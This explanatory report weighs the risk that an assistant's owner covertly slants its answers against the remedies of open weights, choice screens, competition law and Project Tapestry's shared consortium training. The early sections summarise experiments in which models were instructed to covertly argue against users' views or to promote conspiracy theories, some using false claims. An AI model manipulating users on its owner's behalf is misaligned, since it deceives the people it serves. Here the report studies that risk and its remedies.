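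AI raised agreement by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition by 8.3. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the same AI and studying what it would have written in their place, which increased their effect to 9.7 points. In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

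The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote, which was 294 words per message compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. Assistants normally give long answers full of facts, so an owner would not need to give one an unusual style to persuade people.

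In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models could raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But the owner controls both safeguards, so they protect users from outside manipulators much better than from the owner.

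Most people know little about the details of a policy proposal, but they usually have firm views on a presidential candidate. Even so, in an American election experiment that PsyPost described, chats of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, more than advertisements usually achieve. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that models outperformed campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive, and Grok, the assistant with the most notorious owner, was the least.

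Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect on donations had disappeared. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* covers a shorter period and reports effects lasting up to 21 days. In that experiment, AI made people less confident in their political views but did not make them more confident. An owner may therefore find it easier to create doubt than to build support.

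### What eight weeks of covert argument achieved

In all of these experiments, researchers recruited people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what LeCun fears. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided the voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

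| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw a mention.

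The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain their small effect. After adjusting for people who never received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on those who did, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. The covert arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

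A smaller test in the same project is more relevant to LeCun's argument than either headline figure, because the user raised the subject and got what looked like an ordinary answer, which is how a slanted assistant would usually work. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a favourable view of social media and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was about half that of the open conversation, although the topics differ and the researchers had told people what to discuss.

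### What a 1 percent shift would mean in an election

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, half of them use the same assistant, and its slant changes the views of 1 percent of those users:

10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 50,000 people

The 1 percent matches the covert result in the table, but that estimate is very uncertain. Applied to 5 million users, the interval runs from 80,000 people moving away from the owner's position to 185,000 moving toward it. The calculation also assumes that a result about basic income applies to election issues. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have fixed views on it, and they would expect a smaller effect in a high-profile contest.

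Their assistant also argued against whatever each user believed, whereas an owner with a political aim would argue for one side. If half the users already agree with the owner, only the other half can be persuaded, and the total drops to 25,000. Rival assistants that lean the other way could reduce it further.

A changed opinion may not change a vote, either, because someone can change their mind about a policy and still support the same party. When a person does switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by two votes, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The 50,000 changed opinions could therefore move the margin by at most 100,000 votes, or 1 percentage point of the total vote, which is enough to decide a close election.

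Open persuasion could matter more despite reaching fewer people. Eight percent of American adults use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). If 8 percent of the 5 million users asked about the election and the assistant changed the views of 21 percent of them, that would be 84,000 people. The real number would probably be far lower, because views on candidates are harder to change than views on basic income and blatant persuasion would put many users off.

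### Reasons to expect a small effect

Some researchers think the danger is mostly theoretical. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuasion tool, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also doubts that AI that persuades people in experiments will easily influence them in the real world. But the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence against covert steering by an assistant's owner, because the effect that Velez and colleagues measured would be very hard to detect without an experiment.

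A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps and includes both when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Few conversations give a chatbot a chance to influence voters. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures from its developer, Anthropic, that Velez and colleagues cite.

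People also consult other sources. Lee reports that of the 8 percent of adults who use chatbots for election information, 71 percent use them to check things they have heard or read elsewhere. Having other sources offers some protection, but these people also rely on the assistant to judge what they learned there. Forty percent of the same group, or about 3 percent of all adults, ask for suggestions on how to decide their vote.

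A model can still persuade users who suspect it of bias, though less effectively. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a conversation with a model lowered belief in a misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people first given a strong warning that the model was politically biased, the drop was 0.86 points, a little over a quarter smaller.

An owner could also lose customers if users notice the bias. The covert group in the eight-week experiment rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not trust it noticeably less or send significantly fewer messages. However, the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment could not show whether unpaid users would have left. Leaving is also harder when the assistant is built into a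 phone or a search page.

The covert experiment tested only a restrained instruction to slip in arguments about one policy. Velez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for persuasion, or feeding it biased sources, could have larger effects. They also did not test an assistant that leaves out inconvenient facts when a user asks a direct question. Such an assistant would not have to wait for a chance to bring up the topic, and its users would see no argument that might make them suspicious.

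## Choosing how open a platform must be and what other remedies it needs

An assistant's owner can slant its answers, cut users off, read what they ask and raise the price. Opening a model weakens some of these powers, and which ones depends on what the developer opens.

### What a developer can open

| What the developer opens | Power the owner loses | Power the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A paper on the method | None over existing users, though a rich rival can build something similar | All four |
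| The weights | Cutting off, watching or silently changing the answers of anyone who runs a copy | All four over people who use the owner's own service |
| A free licence | Setting the price alone, since any host may offer the model for less | Control of the next version and its licence |
| The training code | Being the only one able to repeat the training, if outsiders can also get the data | Control of the next version |
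| The training data | Hiding what shaped the answers | Choosing the data for the next version |
| A say in decisions | Changing the licence or the next version alone | Withdrawing its money and computing power |

Releasing a model's weights shifts the most power to its users. A library that runs its own copy can't be cut off from the model, and nobody outside the library sees what its readers ask. The library can also tell whether anyone has altered the model by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if even one weight in the file does.

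However, these powers pass to whoever runs a copy of the model. Most people will use open models through a company's app, and that company can log their questions, add hidden instructions or close their accounts, just as OpenAI can. Users are better off mainly because another company can offer the same model if the first one misbehaves, provided the licence allows it.

Training code and data are mostly useful for finding out why a model is slanted. A researcher who suspects that a model favours one government can search the training text for that government's publications, then compare small models trained with and without them. Removing the cause from the full model means paying to train the base model again, so almost everybody will settle for fine-tuning.

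Outsiders seldom get a say in decisions about open AI platforms. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022, so other companies that depend on it now help to run it. None of the companies behind the leading open models seems to have done the same with a model, so each can still tighten the licence or stop releasing weights.

### The standard for open-source AI, and three examples

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

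Under the last requirement, developers must describe all the training data, including what they can't share, and say where to get the parts that are public or for sale, but they don't have to release the data itself. Medical records and copyrighted books are the usual reasons for this compromise. Some free-software advocates reject it because a person who can't get the same data can't really repeat the training. For LeCun's purpose, a good description is probably enough to suggest where a model's slant came from, though not to prove it.

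Readers can easily check a model against the wrong list, because the ten points that Mozilla prints as the OSI definition come from the older software definition, which does not mention training data.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in early December 2026, is closed. Anthropic keeps the weights and therefore all four powers, subject to its contracts and the law. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, is open-weight, so anyone can download it, but the licence carries conditions. Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers, comes closest to the full standard because the consortium released the weights, the data and the training code. The OSI definition is therefore achievable, even though none of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined met it.

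### Kimi K3 and its licence

Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, lists a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure released with the weights, but no training data. The model has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), which take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 20 of them.

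K3 was good enough to worry the closed laboratories. It entered in first place on Arena's front-end coding ranking, where people vote between anonymous answers. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It was weaker at professional office work, where Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points. By the usual formula, a model with that lead wins about 63 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

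The licence, which stands in full in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone use, alter and sell the model free of charge, with two main exceptions:

- A company that rents out access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

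Neither condition covers internal use, so a hospital can run K3 for its own staff without meeting either. A small firm can also use K3 to build an assistant for the public. But the first condition applies to the hosting companies that would otherwise compete with Moonshot on price, and Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud reseller exceeds it. This condition also means that K3 would fail the OSI definition even if Moonshot published all its data, because some users have to ask permission.

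Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the previous model, K2, had only the display condition. On the day K3 was released, he found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. They may have had agreements with Moonshot, or a model of that size may cost that much to run.

A host can add its own restrictions. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models, calls them "proprietary models" and forbids its customers to use them or their output to build anything that competes with the models. A group that wants to build a rival assistant would do better to download the weights than to use such a host.

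Price draws many users to open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models 70 to 90 percent cheaper than equally capable closed ones. That discount has shrunk at the top of the market. Willison (2026) noted in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla recorded as the first list-price increase by an open developer.

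### Who supplies the open models

Alibaba's Qwen family leads Google's and Meta's in both downloads and derivative models. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) that people downloaded Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from Hugging Face between January and August 2026, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives the better-known figure of 3 billion, but it includes downloads from other sites, so it isn't comparable with the Google and Meta counts. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of derivative models as 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Meta's total works out to about 58,000.

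The best regional figures are a little older. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads up to March 2026. Chinese models had 56 percent of them, American models 35 percent and European models 8 percent. China's lead was larger among new derivative models, of which it had 70 percent in February 2026. Europe's share of these was 58 percent in January 2024, thanks to the French company Mistral, but had fallen to 4 percent by February 2026.

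Download counts are a rough measure. Every request to the file server counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds hundreds a year, while a bank that copies a model once and runs it for thousands of staff adds one. About three quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than K3. The counts are therefore a better guide to what developers experiment with than to who makes the strongest models. OpenRouter's counts of text processed are closer to real use. Chinese companies had 72.7 percent of its open-model total in January 2026, with DeepSeek at 31.1 percent and Xiaomi at 27.2 percent.

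Developers can choose among hundreds of open models, but 69 percent of new derivative models in February 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen and 11 percent on Meta's models. Squaring and adding those two shares gives a concentration index of at least 4,880, higher than the 3,968 for assistant apps in October. February was unusual because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. But Qwen had held at least 40 percent since May 2025, with Meta and Google at about 10 percent each, and those shares put the index at 1,800 or more.

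### How far open models trail closed ones

The newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and found the first public closed model that had matched it. The table compares these results with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The figure for hacking skill comes from *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings.

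| Source | Date or period | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available each day | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, on hacking skill only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
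| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |

Some of the spread comes from method. Epoch AI's general comparison counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. Requiring an outright higher score would raise its 2026 average lag from four months to six. The choice of test matters too. K3.1 Pro ranked second on a different index from Artificial Analysis when it launched in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

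The lag also grows every day until the next open release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although its performance had not declined.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think the true gap is wider. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the comparison leaves those models out.

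LeCun's step 4 requires open platforms to stay close to the best, and for most of what people ask an assistant, a three-month lag is close enough. But open models that run on limited hardware are further behind. Mozilla puts the best open model that runs on a single server 10 index points below the leader, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below. A school that wants an assistant whose conversations nobody else can read must either accept a lag much longer than 93 days or rent a larger model from a host and give up some privacy.

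### Whether a few Chinese suppliers are enough

Chinese open-weight models do protect their users from being cut off. The US government could force foreign users off Fable 5 in June 2026, but neither it nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of Qwen that somebody has already downloaded.

They do much less for variety. The weights may carry censorship that Chinese rules require, and a large share of derivative models now start from one company's choices about training text. Experiments could show whether fine-tuning can undo those choices, but builders who don't check for a slant have no reason to try.

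Companies could also stop releasing open models. Alibaba, the biggest supplier, already holds back some of its better models. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid interface. Moonshot set stricter terms for K3 than for K2. Meta, once the main American supplier, had retreated from open release before it published new open models in the summer of 2026. The US government considered banning open models after K3 but decided against it.

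Avoiding Chinese models has since become less of a disadvantage, because Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. On Raschka's measure, Ergo trails K3.1 Pro by 84 days. A government that distrusts Chinese models can therefore refuse them and fall about three months behind, but it would depend on one American company being willing to continue releasing weights.

"Right now, it's a U.S. versus China question," Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian told Axios in July. This is a poor result for the open-platform argument, which was meant to free everyone else from dependence on both countries. Several competing suppliers in two rival countries are safer than one supplier, since a single government would struggle to stop them all. But they don't provide the range of languages, values and owners that LeCun describes, and the collapse in Europe's share suggests the market is moving away from that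 range.

### What stays concentrated when models are open

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) doubt that openness does much to reduce concentrated power. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they grant that open models can be transparent and that others can reuse and extend them. But a company that has a model's weights still needs chips, data, workers to label and rate that data, software tools and a way to reach customers. These are scarce, and a few large firms control most of them. Large firms can even gain from openness, because outside developers improve tools that suit the firms' own products and because the word "open" helps them argue against regulation.

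Later evidence supports much of this. In the developer survey Mozilla published, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint was the cost of computing. Distribution is also tightening. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, one of the main places where developers switch between models. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, similarly calls fair access to computing power and data essential alongside "responsible openness" in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

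The critique is weaker on competition among developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot were small companies compared with Google, yet they forced the largest laboratories to respond. Björkegren cites research on one marketplace where the split between open and closed models changes with their prices and abilities, as one would expect if they were real competitors. Widder, Whittaker and West wrote before most of this happened.

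Defenders of open release also reply that a developer can't withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded. This is true however concentrated chips and data are. The copy gives a hospital or a ministry a fallback, and so more bargaining power with a closed supplier, even if it never runs the copy. This protection weakens over time. A copy of K3.1 Pro from November 2026 will work just as well in 2028, but it won't have information about events since its release unless someone connects it to a search index, and newer models will probably be far better.

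Critics and defenders of openness are mostly talking about different kinds of power. Open weights take away the power to cut people off from a model, but they do little to weaken the power that comes from owning the data centre, the search index or the app on the home screen.

### What other remedies would do

Several remedies work on those other powers, and most of them apply to closed assistants too.

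A choice screen makes people pick an assistant when they set up a phone, so that the maker's own doesn't win by default. This addresses step 2, the control of assistants by a few firms. Evidence from search engines suggests it may achieve little. In an experiment reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025), making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Paying people to try Bing for two weeks worked much better, and 33 percent of those who accepted wanted to keep it. People may need to use a rival assistant for a while before they can make a meaningful choice from a list of names.

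Interoperability also addresses step 2, by making it easier to leave. Developers already have a good deal of it. Willison tried K3.1 Pro with a general tool that can send questions to any service that copies OpenAI's interface, so changing supplier took little more than a new web address and a key. Ordinary users have no such simple way to switch, and an assistant that remembers two years of conversations and has access to someone's email is hard to give up. A rule that let people move their history to a competitor would help them more than another downloadable model. It would need strict security, because that history is extremely private.

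Competition law can open up parts of a platform that open weights do not, such as distribution and search data. In September 2025, the court that had found Google's search monopoly illegal barred the company from exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini app. It also ordered Google to share part of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified rivals. Google appealed. For someone building an assistant on an open model, access to that index could be more useful than better weights. But this remedy was slow to arrive, as the government had filed the case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

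Step 3, the owner's slant, needs a different remedy. A rule that companies must publish their assistants' hidden instructions takes almost no effort to follow, and it lets outsiders see changes to those instructions. When xAI rewrote Grok's instructions in July 2025, outsiders could read the new wording because the company had begun to publish it. But the instructions don't show slant that comes from fine-tuning or from the choice of search results, and users have to trust that the published text is complete. The rule therefore works best alongside regular tests of the answers that real accounts receive.

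Publicly funding an assistant changes who owns it, which addresses step 2 directly. Public funding makes most sense where no company expects to earn anything. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Competing with the leading assistants is harder. The largest version of Apertus in its first release, in September 2025, had 70 billion parameters, one fortieth as many as K3. A government owner also has its own views, so a public assistant would need an independent board like those that protect good public broadcasters.

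Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, start from step 1, the assistant's place between people and the world. They focus on agents, which are assistants that act for people online as well as answering them. An agent that a platform company controls can steer its user towards the company's partners and collect data. They instead want "agent advocates", which individual users control. An agent advocate would still stand between its user and what they read, but it would work for the user.

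The proposal goes further than the other remedies and depends on several of them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar call for public access to computing power, shared standards for interoperability and safety, market rules that stop platforms from shutting out independent agents, and capable models that the platforms don't own. Open-weight models are the obvious choice for the last of these. But an agent that always takes its user's side may tell people what they want to hear, which is more likely to feed the division Fridman fears than to cure it.

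### Whether openness is the only way

LeCun's claim that open platforms are "the only way" to get a wide choice of assistants is too strong if it is about choice in general. Seven closed or mostly closed assistants already compete for the public, and the gap between first and second place has narrowed a great deal since 2025. Rules on defaults and data could narrow it further without anyone releasing model weights.

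The case for open weights is stronger for countries and groups that can't afford to train a base model. They could rent a closed model and fine-tune it through its developer's service, but they could use it only as long as the developer and its government allowed. To be safe from a cut-off, they need the weights on their own machines, though the weights don't have to be public. A ministry can buy a private copy under contract, as some customers of Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere do. This suits a rich ministry better than a volunteer group that works on a language with few speakers and has nothing to offer in return.

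The rival remedies also affect step 5, in which LeCun weighs the danger of concentration against the danger of release. He attributes the whole benefit of having varied assistants to openness. If data sharing, portability and published instructions could provide part of that benefit while the weights stayed closed, only the rest would count in favour of release. That remaining benefit is largest for people whom no company would serve and whom a foreign government might cut off, and smallest for an American choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini.

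## Training a shared open model across many institutions

Groups that can't afford a base model depend on whatever others choose to release, but they could split the cost of training one. If a base model costs *B*, *k* institutions training one together pay about *B*/*k* each, plus whatever they lose by working apart. LeCun adds the condition that nobody hands over their data, because a hospital or a national archive often can't do so legally. Federated training meets this condition because the institutions train one model by exchanging weights while keeping their data on site.

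### How separate sites train one model

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing which way to adjust each weight. It adjusts the weights and repeats this step many thousands of times. When many chips share the work, they average their gradients at every step to keep their weights identical. Connections between distant cities such as Mumbai and Melbourne are too slow for this, unlike those inside a data centre.

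*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (2018) analyses a way round this, in which each machine takes many steps alone and the machines average their weights only once in a while. It proves, for problems much simpler than language models, that this needs about as much computation as constant averaging and far less communication. *DiLoCo* (2023) applies the idea to language models. Each round has four steps:

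1. A coordinator sends every site the same weights, *θ*ₜ.
2. Each site takes *H* training steps on its own data. *H* is usually several hundred.
3. Each site subtracts the weights it started with from the weights it ended with, and sends back the change, *Δ*ᵢ.
4. The coordinator averages the changes from all *k* sites and adds the result to the shared model.

In symbols, following *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), the average change is

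*Δ̄* = (*Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂ + … + *Δ*ₖ) / *k*

and the simplest update is

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *η* *Δ̄*

where *η* sets how far to move. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in India and 0.52 in Australia. The changes are 0.06 and 0.02, their average is 0.04, and with *η* = 1 the new shared weight is 0.54.

DiLoCo also uses momentum, a decaying total of past changes that keeps the weights moving in directions on which successive rounds agree. With *v* for that total and *μ* for the fraction of it that survives each round, the full rule is

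*v*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* *v*ₜ + *Δ̄*

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *η* (*Δ̄* + *μ* *v*ₜ₊₁)

The sites can choose how often to merge their models. If they merge after every training step (*H* = 1) and use the simplest update rules, the method is the same as ordinary training in a data centre. If they merge only once, at the end, it amounts to combining finished models, which researchers call souping.

### How long the exchanges take

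An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, or 128 gigabits. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes 128 seconds. Sending Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 12 hours at the same precision. The table shows the total sending time over 10,000 training steps.

| Steps between exchanges | Exchanges | 8 billion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
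|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 15 days | 14 years |
| 50 | 200 | 7 hours | 104 days |
| 500 | 20 | 43 minutes | 10 days |

These times cover only the transfer to the coordinator, and sending the updated model back roughly doubles them. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) notes that each exchange is as large as one in ordinary training. Total communication therefore falls only because there are fewer exchanges.

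Engineers can also shrink the updates they send. They can store each change in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run that compressed its updates by a factor of more than 146, which would cut the 12 hours needed to send an update for a K3-sized model to minutes. Sites can also keep training while an update is on its way and apply it slightly late.

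Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years without methods that reduce the data sent between machines. With these methods, Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit decentralized training any time soon.

### What the method costs in quality

When a site trains alone for 500 steps, its model drifts towards that site's data, and an average of several drifted models is usually a little worse than one model trained on all the data. Epoch AI reports that this drop in quality is small at 500 steps but grows with the number of sites. Training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computing power as training at one site to get the same result. Epoch AI took this figure from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and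 Robustly* (2025) and extended the trend to 10,000 sites, which would need six times as much.

On the same trend, 32 sites would need about 2*B*. Eight institutions would each pay 1.5*B*/8, or 19 percent of the cost of a base model, and 32 would each pay about 6 percent. Even if the true penalty is double the estimate, each institution would pay far less than it would to train a base model alone. The penalty may well be higher than the estimate for institutions with unequal machines and text in different languages.

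Each site also needs enough chips to hold the entire model. At 2 bytes per weight, a K3-sized model fills 70 H100s, and training takes several times more memory. Some projects avoid this requirement by giving each participant a slice of the model. That suits volunteers with gaming computers, but a ministry that wants protection from being cut off needs a complete copy.

### How Project Tapestry began

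Project Tapestry is LeCun's attempt to get governments, universities and companies to train a shared open model together. It grew out of an event the AI Alliance held alongside the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The AI Alliance launched the project in April, with LeCun as chief science adviser and Christopher Nguyen, who runs the company Aitomatic, as chief architect. The AI Alliance's chairman, Anthony Annunziata, works for IBM.

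The first planning workshop took place in Paris on 7 and 8 May, at the offices of the Vietnamese firm FPT Software. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) puts attendance at roughly 30, while Common Crawl (2026), a non-profit that archives the web, puts it at around 50. The workshop report lists 46 attendees, including people who joined online. Participants came from Nvidia, AMD and Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and from the team behind GLM, a Chinese family of open models.

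The workshop settled on a design called N+1, with one shared base model and *N* "sovereign" nodes. Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, expects tens of these nodes. Each node continues training the base model on local data and sends the weight changes to a central node, which merges them and sends out a new base model. Each partner can also fine-tune and keep its own derivative model.

A partner can choose to publish its data, let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it, keep it in-house and share only weight changes, or use it only for its own derivative model.

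The project calls its method "consortium training" because people associate "federated training" with millions of phones that each hold a little data. A Project Tapestry (2026) reference document acknowledges that the two methods use much the same mathematics and differ in who takes part and who governs.

Project Tapestry does not yet have its own base model. Its *Base Model Training Work Group* plans to start from an existing open-weight model and move to consortium-owned ones once there is enough money, data and experience. The first version may therefore inherit choices made by the companies the project wants to be independent of, though the group says the starting model must be replaceable.

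India made the largest early commitment. In June 2026, the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, would lead India's part in the project and help direct the work on distributed training. FPT and Vietnam's National Innovation Center are also involved.

### What the first run found

The first test, Milestone Zero, finished on 1 September 2026. Sites at BharatGen, at Monash University in Australia, in Sydney and in Virginia trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports three findings about training and a cultural-tuning result that the project team found disappointing.

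Merging more often worked better. With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The project page does not specify the measure, which matters because a model whose prediction error rises by a third is nearly useless, while one that gains a third less from its extra training may still be worth having.

The finding seems at odds with the small losses at 500 steps in the DiLoCo research. The most likely reason is that Tapestry's sites merged very few times. Cutting 20 merges to 10 is a modest change, but cutting two to one makes the process close to souping.

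For a small model, the remedy of merging every 50 steps instead of every 500 adds only about six hours of sending time over the run in the table above. For a model of K3's size, it adds more than three months unless compression works well, so the finding matters most for the frontier model that Tapestry hopes to eventually build.

Second, uneven hardware limited the exchange. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, finished training on its data first, and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. A consortium of one rich country and several poor ones will have this problem constantly. The fast sites waste expensive chips if they wait for the slow ones. If they don't wait, the shared model mostly reflects their own data, which would reproduce on a smaller scale the concentration that LeCun wants to avoid.

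Third, local training continued when a partner disconnected. The other sites carried on from its latest update, and no site waited beyond a set limit. Of the three results, this is the most encouraging for anyone worried about a cut-off, because a country that lost its connection to the consortium through a cable fault or a foreign government's order would still have a working model and could keep improving it.

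The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026) described the run as the project's first technical milestone. Milestone One, planned for September to November, was to use more nodes and search for the best merging schedule when sites have very different hardware. On 30 November, the newest posts on the AI Alliance's blog included no results from Milestone One.

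### How earlier runs compare

Companies that want to train models on volunteers' computers have done much larger runs. A common estimate of the computation a run needs, in arithmetic operations, is 6 × weights × training tokens. The table applies this formula to three runs done over the internet and two national models.

| Model | Trained by | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
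| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect's network | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI's network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributor nodes | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| K2-65B | UAE-led group | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss consortium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Training Pluralis-8B took 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics chips. According to *Agora* (2026), its training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in one place, even though nodes kept failing. Participants could join and leave Covenant-72B's training freely, and its makers found the model competitive with conventionally trained models of similar scale.

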